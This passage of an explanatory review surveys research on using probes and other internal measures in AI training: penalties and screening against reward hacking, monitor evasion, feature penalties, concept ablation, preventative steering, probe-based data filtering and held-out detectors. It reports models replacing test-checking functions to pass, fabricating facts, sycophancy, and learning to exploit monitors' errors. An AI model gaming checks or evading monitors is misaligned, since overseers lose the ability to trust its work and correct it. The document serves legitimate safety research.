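The failed run with the 90% monitor did not involve evasion, since no model can learn to exploit random errors. The penalty was too small. A flagged hack earned 3.5 − 3 = 0.5, the same as an honest but wrong solution, and a missed hack earned the full 3.5. Hacking therefore earned an average of

0.9 · 0.5 + 0.1 · 3.5 = 0.8

which was more than an honest failure. With a miss rate m and a penalty P, hacking earns less than honest failure only if

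3.5 − (1 − m) · P < 0.5, or P > 3/(1 − m)

This applies the earlier condition for honesty to earn more reward than cheating to a problem that the model can't solve, where honesty loses 3 points and cheating loses none. At a miss rate of 10%, the penalty has to exceed 3.33, and Wong and colleagues calculate that a penalty of 4 would have lowered the average reward for hacking to −0.1. A larger penalty also takes more reward from honest replies that the monitor flags by mistake.

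Screening failed more often than penalties, with hacking rising above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run across all the monitors. The reason can be seen in an example where 16 replies to one prompt include 10 flagged hacks, 1 missed hack and 5 honest failures. Training compares each reward with the group's average, and if the hacks resemble one another, their updates roughly add up.

| Response to a flag | Advantage of the missed hack | Total for the 10 flagged hacks | Net push towards hacking |
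|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | +2.5 | 0 | +2.5 |
| Penalty of 3 | +2.8 | −1.9 | +0.9 |
| Penalty of 4 | +3.4 | −5.6 | −2.2 |

Screening removes the flagged hacks, so they can't counteract a hack the monitor misses. Missed hacks have more influence as the monitor flags more replies, because fewer replies are left to dilute them. In the failed run with probe screening, the monitor was removing more than half of all replies when hacking became dominant.

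Screening was not completely safe even with a perfect monitor. The hacking rate rose to 0.9%, although no hack contributed to an update. Some replies solved the problem and also replaced the checking function. These counted as correct, so training also reinforced replacing the function.

### Signs of evasion

Wong and colleagues found signs that some models had learned to exploit their monitors. In the runs that ended in hacking, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the first ten steps and the last ten, whereas in other runs it fell slightly or rose. In one probe run and one judge run, the model's replies also changed in ways that may have made hacks harder to detect. Wong and colleagues treat this evidence as suggestive because there were too few runs for a statistical test.

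Their later work states the point more firmly. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a 2026 workshop paper, added a second environment, in which Qwen3-4B gives medical advice and earns part of its reward for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best countermeasures kept hacking from rising significantly and performed about as well as training without a loophole, though results varied between runs. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) then added a third environment, in which the model writes biographies and can earn reward by making up facts.

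In experiments in the programming environment, models could learn to evade even highly accurate monitors, because both probes and language-model judges make systematic errors. Monitors that gave the model more information to learn from, such as a numerical score instead of a yes-or-no verdict, suppressed hacking better, but models evaded them more often.

Wong and colleagues used these findings to design better monitors for the other two environments. In the version for a workshop at ICML, a machine learning conference, they report that hacking fell from between 70% and 100% to zero across runs. In the fuller paper, they claim only that some of the countermeasures reduced hacking to its level before training. The monitors also include language-model judges, so neither result shows the effect of probes alone.

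### A shortcut score inside the advantage

Wong and colleagues fitted their probe on examples of the hacks they wanted to prevent. A developer often won't have such examples, because nobody has noticed the loophole yet. In *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, Wu and Tang (2026) tried a more general measure in the same programming environment. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about everyday situations, in which one sentence describes someone taking an illegitimate shortcut and the other describes someone doing the job properly. In one pair, a worker whose employer counts closed support tickets either closes them without fixing anything or solves the underlying problems.

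They computed the difference between the model's activations for the two sentences in each pair and averaged it over 60 pairs. The result is a direction d, and the shortcut score of a reply with activations h is

s = h · d

The direction ranked all 20 remaining pairs correctly. During training, it also tracked hacking more closely than similar directions for deception and awareness of being tested did, even though none of the sentences were about programming.

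To use the score, Wu and Tang standardise it within each group of replies to the same prompt, so that z is the number of standard deviations by which a reply exceeds the group's average. Only replies with a positive z lose reward. They tested two rules:

Additive: r' = r − α · z

Multiplicative: r' = r · (1 − α · sigmoid(z))

They call the method advantage modification, because the change comes just before the training algorithm turns rewards into advantages. With α = 2, the hacking rates on new problems were as follows:

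| Model | No countermeasure | Additive | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% | 64.8% | 24.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9% | 47.8% | 15.1% |

The multiplicative rule also preserved more of Phi-4-mini's programming ability. The model solved 12.0% of the LeetCode test problems after training with this rule, compared with 1.2% after training with no countermeasure and 15.2% after training in an environment without the flaw.

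At α = 2, the multiplicative rule turns the reward into a penalty whenever z is positive, rather than just discounting it as Wu and Tang describe. Sigmoid(z) is then above 0.5, which makes the factor in brackets negative. A successful hack with a reward of 3.5 and z = 1 ends up with about −1.6. The same hack ends up with 1.5 under the additive rule, and with 0.94 under the multiplicative rule at α = 1. Both are more than the 0.5 for an honest failure. This probably explains why Phi-4-mini's hacking rate under the multiplicative rule was still 84.0% at α = 1 and fell to 24.9% at α = 2. As with the fixed penalties, success depended on making a typical hack earn less than an honest failure.

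The harsh rule also penalises correct solutions that score above average, and it left Phi-4-mini hacking on a quarter of the problems. Wu and Tang didn't compare their score with a fitted probe or a language-model judge. They say they took the activations from the last token of the prompt, but these would be identical for every reply in a group, so z would always be zero. Presumably the scores in the experiment came from the replies.

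Wu and Tang also checked whether reinforcement learning changes the shortcut direction. They recomputed it in models trained with and without access to the loophole, and its cosine similarity to the original was at least 0.99, where 1 means identical. Neither model was trained against the score, so the result doesn't show that the direction stays the same when training penalises it.

### Failures, and hacks that anyone can read

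Two Stanford course projects, which are weaker evidence than the larger studies, reported failures, one on arithmetic and the other on sycophancy. In the arithmetic project, using scores from a near-perfect correctness probe as the reward cut the model's accuracy by 22 to 25 percentage points. This may be a case of extremal failure, in which training moves the answers out of the range where the probe was accurate.

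A probe may also be unnecessary. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, the small experiment described earlier in which a model exploited a faulty answer checker, found that probes revealed little beyond what the output already showed. The same could be true of the LeetCode loophole, because a reply that replaces the checking function has to contain the replacement. A simple text search could therefore find every attempt, although only the hidden tests can show whether the solution is also wrong.

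However, information in the text is useful only if the monitor can extract it. In Wong and colleagues' experiment, Haiku read the full replies and correctly identified 67% of the held-out examples, whereas the probe separated hacks from other replies almost perfectly. Wong and colleagues think a more expensive judge would have done better. Goodfire's probes also beat Gemma's written ratings, but they only imitated Gemini with web search. In these experiments, probes were mainly a cheap substitute for a better reader, and none of the studies based rewards on a probe that detected something no reader of the text could have found.

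### Comparing the results

| Study | Signal in the reward | Activations used | KL penalty | Honest route to a high reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | Probability that an error is resolved | Frozen copy | 0.02, with the reference model replaced every 192 steps | Nearly always, since the model can retract | 10% fewer hallucinations unaided, 58% fewer with monitoring |
| Wong and colleagues, penalty | Probe verdict on hacking | Probe fitted on the original model | Not stated | On some problems; about 20% of attempts succeeded before training | 0 of 3 runs hacked |
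| Wong and colleagues, screening | Same verdict, used to remove replies | Probe fitted on the original model | Not stated | Same | 1 of 3 runs hacked |
| Wu and Tang, multiplicative | Shortcut score | Model in training | None in the stated objective | Rarely | Hacking fell from 99.9% to 24.9% and from 78.9% to 15.1% |

The availability of an honest route is the best-supported explanation of the differences, because researchers have varied it directly. When Wu and Tang replaced the hard problems with easy ones, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never settled into hacking, even without a countermeasure. Llama-3.2-3B solved fewer of the easy problems and still settled into hacking. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct solutions per step could contribute to training, and the lower the limit, the sooner both models turned to hacking. Wong and colleagues also found that adding easier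 problems can reduce hacking. Goodfire's task provides an honest route almost by design, since a model that doesn't know a fact can still withdraw a false claim.

The value of a frozen copy is harder to judge. Goodfire's task, model, probes and KL penalty all differ from those in the programming studies, so its better results can't be attributed to the copy. Its data suggest that the copy made little practical difference, because the probes worked equally well on the student's activations at the end of training. The probes might have become less accurate on those activations if the reward had been computed from them from the start. A direct test would train the same model twice, changing only whether the probe is applied to the student's activations or the frozen copy's.

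The effect of the KL penalty is also hard to isolate. Goodfire's reference model moved along with the student partway through training, so the penalty limited how fast the student changed more than how much it could change overall. Wong and colleagues found no significant relationship between a monitor's accuracy and the amount of hacking. Most of their runs ended with either almost no hacking or a rate of 40% to 60%, and with three runs per combination, the difference between zero and one failed runs could easily be chance. All the experiments ran for only a few hundred steps, so they can't rule out evasion that takes longer to develop.

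A probe's accuracy may fall for reasons other than pressure from the probe. After follow-up experiments in the LeetCode environment, one researcher proposed that a model trained on its own hacks stops representing them as deceptive. Training without a probe in the reward lowered the probe's score on a fixed set of hacks by 0.17, and the model endorsed overriding the tests on 10 of 20 questions, up from 6. With a probe penalty, the score fell by 0.25 and the number of endorsements rose to 14. The researcher then trained the original model to imitate hacks written by the penalised models, with no probe and no reinforcement learning. The score fell by 0.27 and endorsements rose to 12, so learning from the text of those hacks was enough to produce most of the change. The penalty still seems to have had an indirect effect, by selecting which hacks the model learned from.

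## Representation penalties, activation edits and data filtering in fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning and standard DPO use text the developer has already collected, so the model does not generate replies during training and cannot find ones that a probe misses. A developer can still use a probe or other internal measure at this stage, either to change what the model learns from the text or to choose which text it learns from.

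### A toxicity probe in the loss and in the labels

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, by Jan Wehner and Mario Fritz, tests both uses on Gemma-3-1B, a small open model. Wehner and Fritz chose a version without alignment training because the aligned version hardly ever writes anything toxic. The model replied to toxic comments from online discussions, and an existing text classifier labelled each reply as toxic or not. They then fitted linear probes to predict those labels from the average activations at layer 20, using 500 replies per probe.

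In the first experiment, they fine-tuned the model on 10,000 toxic comments and added the probe's score to the loss as a penalty, so that gradients passed through the probe. A developer might want this if a dataset contains useful information written in abusive language. Plain fine-tuning raised the share of toxic replies from 0.22 to 0.38. With the penalty, it rose to 0.35, whether they used one probe or cycled through ten.

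Each test used 100 prompts, so the gain from the penalty amounts to three replies. In a preliminary comparison, plain fine-tuning gave 0.40 and what appears to be the same ten-probe setting gave 0.37, so results can shift by two replies between runs. Making the ten-probe penalty up to 1,000 times stronger produced values between 0.32 and 0.37, with no steady trend. The penalty also had to counteract the ordinary loss, which rewarded the model for predicting toxic comments.

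In the second experiment, the probe scored replies before training began. The original model wrote five replies to each prompt, and DPO used the one with the lowest probe score as the preferred reply and the one with the highest as the rejected reply. Toxicity fell from 0.23 to 0.14 with one probe and to 0.15 with the average of ten. When the text classifier ranked the replies instead, toxicity fell to 0.11, but the comparison favours the classifier because it also graded the results.

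Wehner and Fritz then checked whether two kinds of probes could still distinguish toxic replies from harmless ones. They fitted the held-out probes on separate data and never used them in training. They fitted the retrained probes on the finished model's activations.

| Training | Toxic replies | AUC, training probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.38 | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
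| Loss penalty, 1 probe | 0.35 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Loss penalty, 10 probes | 0.35 | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |
| DPO, text classifier | 0.11 | None used | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, 1 probe | 0.14 | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, 10 probes | 0.15 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The loss penalty made the training probe slightly less accurate, as expected from the Goodhart argument. But the largest drop came after DPO with the text classifier, which used no probe. The held-out probes then had an AUC of 0.866, and even newly fitted ones reached only 0.770. As with ordinary reinforcement learning, keeping a probe out of training doesn't guarantee that it will stay accurate.

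Wehner and Fritz suggest that ranking replies by probe score encourages the model to keep the features the probe detects. This is hard to reconcile with how DPO works, because the model receives only pairs of texts, whichever tool ranked them. Alternatively, the classifier may have removed the most obvious toxicity and left milder cases that are harder to separate.

The difference may also be chance. If the AUC was computed on the same 100 test replies, it depends on only 11 toxic replies for the model trained with the classifier. Moving one of them from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUC by 1/11, or about 0.09, more than the gap between 0.866 and 0.938. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition once and describe their results as noisy. They also can't tell whether the model trained on probe rankings stopped producing toxic thoughts or only stopped writing them down.

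An earlier experiment avoided the question of probe damage by leaving the language model's weights unchanged. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) fitted a sycophancy probe to a reward model's activations and subtracted the probe's score from the reward. A language model wrote up to 32 pieces of feedback on a poem, and they kept the one with the highest adjusted reward. As the number of candidates grew, the feedback depended less on whether the user claimed to like the poem, whereas with the unadjusted reward it depended more. A probe can thus correct a known bias in a reward model, but the experiment did not test whether the probe would remain reliable during training.

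### Penalising features that cause the behaviour

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow bad habit, such as giving wrong financial advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) tries to prevent it with a loss penalty that is more selective than a penalty on a single probe score.

They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They let misalignment develop in one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and looked for the features at layer 20 that had changed most. To check that a feature caused the misalignment, they tested whether pushing the original model's activations along it produced misaligned answers, and whether pushing the misaligned copy's activations the other way reduced them. They kept 20 features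 that passed both tests.

During a fresh round of fine-tuning, a frozen copy of the original model processes the same text. If misalignment strengthens a feature, and the feature has the value z in the model and z₀ in the copy, the penalty is

max(0, z − z₀)²

If z₀ is 2, a rise to 5 incurs a penalty of 9, and a fall to 1 incurs no penalty. For features that misalignment weakens, the penalty applies to falls instead. It does not restrict any other changes to the model.

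Without the penalty, 40% of the model's answers to unrelated test prompts were misaligned after training on the financial advice. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21%. A very strong one reduced it to 2.8%, but made 12% of the answers incoherent. Freezing the layers after layer 20 largely avoided the incoherence and still cut misalignment from 38% to 3%. Across six training datasets, a penalty on the same 20 features reduced misalignment by 93% on average, and the model learned its narrow task almost as well as it did without the penalty.

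This penalty may have worked so much better than the one in the toxicity experiment for two reasons. First, a causal test was used to choose which features to penalise. Penalising random features, or ones chosen only because they had changed, gave a partial reduction or none. Second, the model could fit the financial data without becoming misaligned elsewhere, so the penalty conflicted less with the ordinary loss.

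When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more passes through the data, however, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. Freezing the later layers did not prevent this. Replacing the activations at the penalised layer, layer 20, with the original model's during generation did remove the misalignment, so the problem was already present at that layer. A second search there found other features that influenced misalignment, and penalising both sets kept the misalignment rate lower. Training had most likely rebuilt the behaviour from features outside the first set, which is a case of representation-level evasion.

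### Removing a direction during training

A developer can also edit the activations while the model trains and stop editing them once training ends. Casademunt and colleagues, a team that included Neel Nanda, introduced one such method in 2025 and called it concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT). It has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the task and record how its activations differ from the original's.
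2. Find the main directions in which they differ. For each one, a person or a language model reads the texts that activate it most strongly and judges whether it represents the unwanted concept.
3. Fine-tune the original model on the same task, removing the unwanted directions from its activations at every step.
4. Use the finished model without the removal.

For a single direction q of length 1, the edit is

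h' = h − (q·h)q

If q = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), then q·h = 2 and h' = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along q. Later layers receive no information along that direction, and no gradient flows back along it. Training has to fit the data another way, ideally by learning the narrow task without the unwanted concept. Removing this component would also impair any useful skill that relies on the same direction.

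CAFT's edit changes both the activations and the gradients, and its developers later tested the two effects separately on two models. In one model, changing only the activations worked almost as well as the full method. In the other, this did nothing, but blocking only the gradients recovered most of the benefit. The developers don't know why one effect matters more than the other.

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared CAFT with rival methods in nine set-ups where the training data taught a wanted trait together with an unwanted one. In one, the model learned to answer in French from replies that also gave reckless advice about extreme sports. A good method would keep the French and prevent the recklessness from spreading to other subjects. On average, CAFT was not among the best of the existing methods. However, the results varied widely between set-ups, and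 the paper changed the first step of CAFT by taking the directions from a model trained only on the unwanted trait.

### Adding a direction during training

Preventative steering does the reverse and adds the unwanted trait during fine-tuning. It uses persona vectors, which are directions in the activations that correspond to character traits such as sycophancy. To build one, a developer has a model answer the same questions with instructions to show the trait and with instructions to avoid it. The persona vector v is the average activation for the first set of answers minus the average for the second.

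During fine-tuning, the developer adds a multiple of this vector to the activations at every token,

h' = h + αv

and stops adding it when training is finished. As Lambert explains, the addition relieves the model of the need to move in that direction to fit the data.

Suppose a model's activations start at 1 along v, and the training data are easiest to fit when the activations are at 5. Ordinary fine-tuning moves them from 1 to 5, which leaves the model with more of the trait. If the developer adds 4 during training, the activations are already at 5, so training doesn't move them, and they return to 1 when the developer stops adding the vector. If the developer adds 6 instead, the activations are at 7, and the model learns to subtract 2. Without the added vector, the finished model's activations are then at −1, and it has less of the trait than it had at the start.

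Unlike a loss penalty, steering does not push training toward a hidden version of the trait, at least to the extent that the vector captures the trait.

Runjin Chen and Andy Arditi, who helped to develop the method, tested it on a common task in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (2025). They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after the end of its training data. A model can learn such facts individually, or it can become readier to state things it doesn't know, because a new fact and an invention look alike to it. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93% but also made the model hallucinate more. They compared two ways of bringing hallucination back to its original level:

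| Method | Accuracy on the new facts | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Add the vector during training | 79% | Preserved |
| Subtract the vector from the finished model | 37% | Substantially lower |

Chen and Arditi also tried preventative steering on ordinary medical data that doesn't teach any bad trait. Sycophancy and hallucination fell from their starting levels to about zero, as we would expect from the overshoot in the example, and MMLU scores hardly changed.

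### Side effects on refusals

Steering can change a model's safety even when it preserves general knowledge. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that teach hallucination or sycophancy, steered them at various strengths, and measured how often they complied with harmful requests. Refusal rates changed, but general knowledge and coherence barely did.

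With the strongest hallucination steering, the attack success rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 61% to 22% in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 72% to 4% and from 91% to 6% in two Qwen models. Yet the hallucination score stayed at 70% or above in all three. The hallucination data had apparently weakened the models' refusals, and much of the drop in attack success may come from steering counteracting this.

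The effects of sycophancy steering depended on the model and the test. In the larger Qwen model, compliance with unsafe prompts rose from 42% to 59% on one test, fell from 67% to 61% on another and ended where it started on HarmBench. A developer who ran only one of these tests would not have seen that the results disagree. Each figure comes from a single run, so some of the disagreement may be noise.

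Tang and colleagues also suppressed the traits much less than Chen and Arditi did. This may be because they steered one layer instead of all layers, or because their data deliberately taught the trait.

Two studies report better results with other methods. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that their feature penalty balanced safety and task performance better than preventative steering did. Riché and colleagues replaced the steering vector with an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained to produce the unwanted trait. They kept the adapter attached and frozen during fine-tuning, then removed it. In its basic form, this method suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly on average than preventative steering but preserved less of the wanted one. Both groups were testing methods they had invented, and Riché and colleagues caution that the size of their advantage is uncertain.

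None of these studies reports whether a persona vector still detects the trait after training. In the numerical example, the model that ends at −1 instead of 1 would give lower readings on every reply, good or bad. A monitor with a fixed threshold would miss more bad replies, even though training never rewarded evasion.

### Choosing the training data with a probe

A developer can use a probe to remove harmful examples before training, without changing the loss or editing activations. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, applies this to a problem that arose naturally in OLMo 2 7B, an open model. During DPO, the model learned to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused, if the request also contained a formatting instruction.

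Xiao and Aranguri traced the change to the training data in four steps:

1. They collected 150 harmful prompts that the model refused before DPO and answered after it. They ran both responses through the earlier model and averaged the differences in activations, which gave a direction b for the new behaviour.
2. For each of the 378,000 training pairs, they ran the preferred and rejected replies through the same earlier model and took the difference d.
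3. They ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity of the two directions, (b·d)/(|b||d|).
4. They removed the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8% of the data, and repeated DPO from the same starting point.

A high similarity means that a pair pushes the model towards the bad behaviour. In the top-ranked pairs, which scored nearly 0.6, the preferred reply complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. Pairs with strongly negative scores usually pushed the model away from the bad behaviour.

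Removing the 30,000 pairs reduced harmful replies to 120 test prompts by 63%, without worsening results on tests of mathematics, instruction following or needless refusal. Swapping the preferred and rejected labels in the same pairs reduced harmful replies by 78% but slightly lowered mathematics results. Many of these pairs had probably been mislabelled from the start. The replies in the dataset came from 20 language models, and leaving out the four worst sources reduced harmful replies by 84%.

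Goodfire compared the probe with a language-model judge and with a method that estimates each example's influence from gradients. Both did better than the probe when only a few pairs were removed, but the probe did best when 30,000 were removed. Scoring the whole dataset with the probe cost about $30, excluding the cost of building it, compared with $500 for the judge and $320 for the gradient method.

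Selecting training data with a probe puts much less pressure on the probe than using it in a penalty does. Goodfire scored each pair once, on the model before DPO, and removed some pairs from the dataset based on the scores. The scores never entered the loss, and the model couldn't lower them during training by changing its activations or rewording a reply. In the toxicity experiment, the probe-ranked pairs also had fixed scores from the original model, which may be one reason the probes stayed accurate.

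Filtering still creates some pressure, because any harmful lessons left in the data are ones the probe missed. They may account for part of the 37% of the behaviour that remained after filtering, and filtering repeatedly with the same probe would shape the data around what it misses. Goodfire measured the results with a different judge, GPT-5-mini.

Filtering also shows the developer where the behaviour came from. People can read the flagged pairs and repair the source, whereas a penalty leaves the faulty data in place and has to counteract it at every training step. But developers must already know which behaviour to search for. Goodfire has tried to find unexpected behaviours by grouping prompts and training pairs by similarity. This revealed a general rise in compliance with harmful requests, though Goodfire doesn't claim that the grouping would have identified the specific problem with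 formatting instructions.

### Choosing among the lessons in an example

A filter keeps or discards a whole example, but most examples teach several things at once. In a February 2026 essay, Goodfire described a programme called "intentional design", which aims to select among those lessons during training. The essay gives the example of a text that solves simple arithmetic in the style of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic but also starts to talk like a pirate all the time.

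The first step is to split the update into parts that people can name. Goodfire does this with the features of a sparse autoencoder. Let d_k be the direction of feature k, z_k its activation at a given token, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at that token. The feature's share of the update is then

a_k = average over tokens of z_k · (d_k · g)

If z_k is 2 and d_k·g is −0.3 at some token, the product is −0.6, so strengthening the feature there would lower the loss. Automatically generated labels describe what each feature represents. In the pirate example, the list contained arithmetic and pirate speech, but also encouraging language and phrases that begin with "So". A developer could then keep the arithmetic and drop the rest. Goodfire also imagines a language model making these choices for every example, guided by written principles.

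According to Goodfire, deleting a concept's direction from the gradient doesn't stop a model from picking up the concept, because the model learns another way to express it. Suppose, as in the preventative steering example, that fitting the data requires a value of 5 along some direction and the developer holds the model at 1. Any other change that produces the same text still lowers the loss. Goodfire calls this fighting gradient descent, and avoiding it is a central principle of its programme. Preventative steering avoids it by supplying the missing 4, so other changes that would produce the same text no longer lower the loss.

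The essay lists preventative steering and CAFT among its influences, although CAFT fits the principle less well because it removes a direction that training on the data may still reinforce. Goodfire says that algorithms exist for selecting lessons without this problem, but the essay doesn't describe one in detail. Goodfire also acknowledges that current techniques mostly shape fairly simple behaviours, and that the meaning of a model's parts can drift during training, which would make the labels outdated.

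Critics doubt that splitting the update escapes the Goodhart argument. One argues that it would work only if developers could find and correctly interpret every part of the update, and that because they can't, optimisation pressure will move into the parts nobody has interpreted. Another objects that the essay proposes no limit on how hard training optimises and doesn't address the known types of Goodhart failure.

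Misalignment returned in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's longer runs through features they hadn't selected, which supports the first critic. But their method was a penalty, which fights gradient descent in Goodfire's sense, so the result doesn't show that steering would fail in the same way. Steering has a different weakness, which is that if a vector captures only part of a trait, the model can learn the rest without any pressure to hide it. This may be why hallucination stayed above 70% in Tang and colleagues' experiments. A direct test would repeat the longer runs with preventative steering instead of the penalty and check whether misalignment still returns.

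## Keeping an internal measure as a held-out check

Developers normally test a machine learning system on data it wasn't trained on, because a system can do well on familiar examples and still fail on new ones. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* calls this train-test split perhaps the most important rule in machine learning. To apply the rule to an internal measure, the developer needs separate data and also has to keep the measure's scores away from the people and programs that determine how the model changes.

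### Designing the check

If a company wants an honesty probe to help decide whether to release the assistant in the app example, it needs separate labelled conversations for that probe. If it also uses a probe in training, the two probes should use different conversations and preferably different layers, so that they are less likely to make the same mistakes.

Someone who tries a probe on 30 layers of the finished model and reports the best result will probably overstate how well the probe works. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), which looks for signs that a model recognises a test without mentioning it, avoids this by choosing layers on the base model. It builds ten linear probes on that model and chooses layers by their AUC on held-out examples from it. It then keeps each choice fixed when applying the probes to the later model, and uses the same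 layer on every benchmark.

Access to the probe also matters, because the training team can adjust its methods to whatever it learns about the probe. A separate team could hold the probe and its examples and report only whether the model passed. Ten pass-or-fail results can form at most 1,024 different patterns, so they give the trainers much less information than ten exact scores would.

The company also has to decide in advance what counts as a failure. Suppose the probe flags 1% of honest replies and 90% of lies, and the company runs it on 1,000 test conversations. A completely honest model would get about 10 flags. If the probe's errors are independent, it would get more than 20 in fewer than one test in 500, so the company could set the limit at 20. A model that lies in 30 of the conversations would get about 37 flags and almost certainly fail. One that lies in 5 would get about 14 and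 usually pass, so a pass shows only that lies of the kind the probe detects are rare in these conversations.

The company should also decide before the test what it will do if the model fails, because a team with a finished model has an incentive to explain away a bad result. It could retrain the model with changes, roll back to a version saved before the problem appeared, or withhold the model. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, the chance of success on the next attempt depends partly on how far the developer rolls back and how much it learned from the test about the cause. The essay supports training away reward hacking and careless work more than it supports training away scheming, and says developers probably shouldn't deploy a model they have caught scheming.

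### How retries weaken a pass

Each new attempt gives a bad model another chance to pass. If a bad model passes by luck 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten independently trained bad models passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A company that releases the first model to pass could truthfully say that the model passed without mentioning the earlier failures.

Whether it is a mistake to retry training after a model fails a test depends on how often training produces a good model. In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, Matt MacDermott imagines a developer with a list of training ideas, 10% of which produce an aligned model, one with the goals its developer intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of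 being aligned. If the developer discards each model that fails and tries another idea at random, the first model to pass still has a 50% chance of being aligned.

Adding the same test to the loss would probably give a much worse result. MacDermott assumes that every misaligned model that fails the test is very similar to a misaligned model that passes it. Training can then satisfy the test with a tiny change, and the chance that the finished model is aligned stays at about 10%. He compares the two methods to two ways of finding a French speaker to give a million pounds to. Asking strangers to translate a sentence works well, but if the sentence is on a poster advertising the prize, anyone can look up the translation before claiming the money.

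MacDermott's figure of 50% relies on each idea succeeding or failing independently. One reader objected that the outcomes are probably correlated, because alignment may be easy enough for many ideas to work or so hard that almost none do. Suppose the two cases are equally likely, and that 20% of models are aligned in the easy case and none in the hard one. A model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But a developer who retries until something passes will eventually get a pass in either case, so the chance falls to about 35%. If the first nine models fail and the tenth passes, the chance is only 21%, because so many failures suggest that alignment is hard. A company that reports a pass should therefore also report the number of attempts.

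MacDermott replied that testing still helps whenever some ideas work and others don't. He also acknowledged that real developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next, rather than choosing at random. This can fit the model to the test, though experience with ordinary machine learning suggests it does much less damage than training on the test directly.

Developers can also weaken a check unintentionally. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that a company can accidentally put pressure on properties it meant to hold out in many ways, and that its evaluations can then be badly misleading. For example, one team might use a probe's scores to clean a dataset while another relies on the same probe to approve the release. The check would then lose some of its independence, even if neither team knew about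 the other.

### From a loss term to an investigation

Any response to a score can affect later models, so the difference between training on a measure and holding it out is partly a matter of degree. The main uses, in rough order from the most pressure on the measure to the least, are:

| What the developer does with the score | How it influences the model |
|---|---|
| Adds it to the loss | Gradients change the activations that the probe reads |
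| Adds it to the reward | Training reinforces outputs that score well |
| Chooses between finished runs | The developer keeps the run that happened to score best |
| Investigates an alarm | The developer repairs the data or task that caused the problem |
| Withholds the model | The score doesn't change the model |

Choosing between runs can improve the model while making its score less trustworthy, because of the regressional failure described earlier. Under the same assumptions about the probe's errors, the best-scoring of ten runs will on average be about 1.1 standard deviations more honest than a typical run, but the advantage measured by the probe will be 2.2. The developer therefore needs a different measure to find out how honest the chosen model is.

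Some readers think MacDermott draws too sharp a line between training and validation. One argued that the ordinary training objective may already be correlated with the test, and that there is nothing special about the degree of correlation a developer happens to start with. Adding some of the test to training could raise the share of aligned models enough to make up for a pass being less informative. But the developer would have to know how much the share rises and how much less informative a pass becomes, and the latter is hard to measure once the test is part of training.

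Investigating an alarm puts less pressure on the probe because the developer uses the score to look for a cause and then changes something else, as Goodfire did with the preference pairs that taught OLMo 2 7B to comply with harmful requests. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* lists other such responses, including closing the loophole that a model exploited. A developer could also have a language model describe the misbehaviour in general terms, derive a principle from that description and train the model to follow it. According to the essay, this would probably produce less hidden misbehaviour than penalising each case the detector finds.

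Critics of this approach reply that a developer who doesn't understand the problem can hide it just as easily by changing the training task. A repair might stop the model from lying during tests but not elsewhere. Rerunning the same probe after the repair also gives the developer another chance to pass it. A developer who expects several rounds of repair therefore needs one measure to guide the repairs and another that nobody consults until the end.

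### Measures with different blind spots

The second measure is useful only if it detects what the first one misses. Suppose a probe catches 90 of 100 deceptive models. A second probe of equal quality, whose mistakes are independent of the first's, will catch 9 of the remaining 10. If its mistakes are fully correlated with the first's, it will catch none of those 10.

The same distinction matters when detectors are good but aligned models are rare. In one of MacDermott's examples, only 1% of models are aligned, and an aligned model is just twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, so a pass raises the chance of alignment to only 2%. He notes that several decent, independent detectors could together be as good as a single very good one. With detectors as accurate as the one in his first example, passing one test would raise the chance from 1% to about 8%, passing two to 45%, and passing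 three to 88%. If all three detectors made identical mistakes, the chance would stay at about 8% after all three tests.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has proposed a rule that takes this into account. Under it, developers may train on some measures of alignment but should keep others out of training, and should not train on anything remotely similar to the held-out ones. The last condition matters because, in the example of the two probes, training that removes every deceptive model the first probe can catch leaves the 10 it misses, and a similar probe would probably miss them too.

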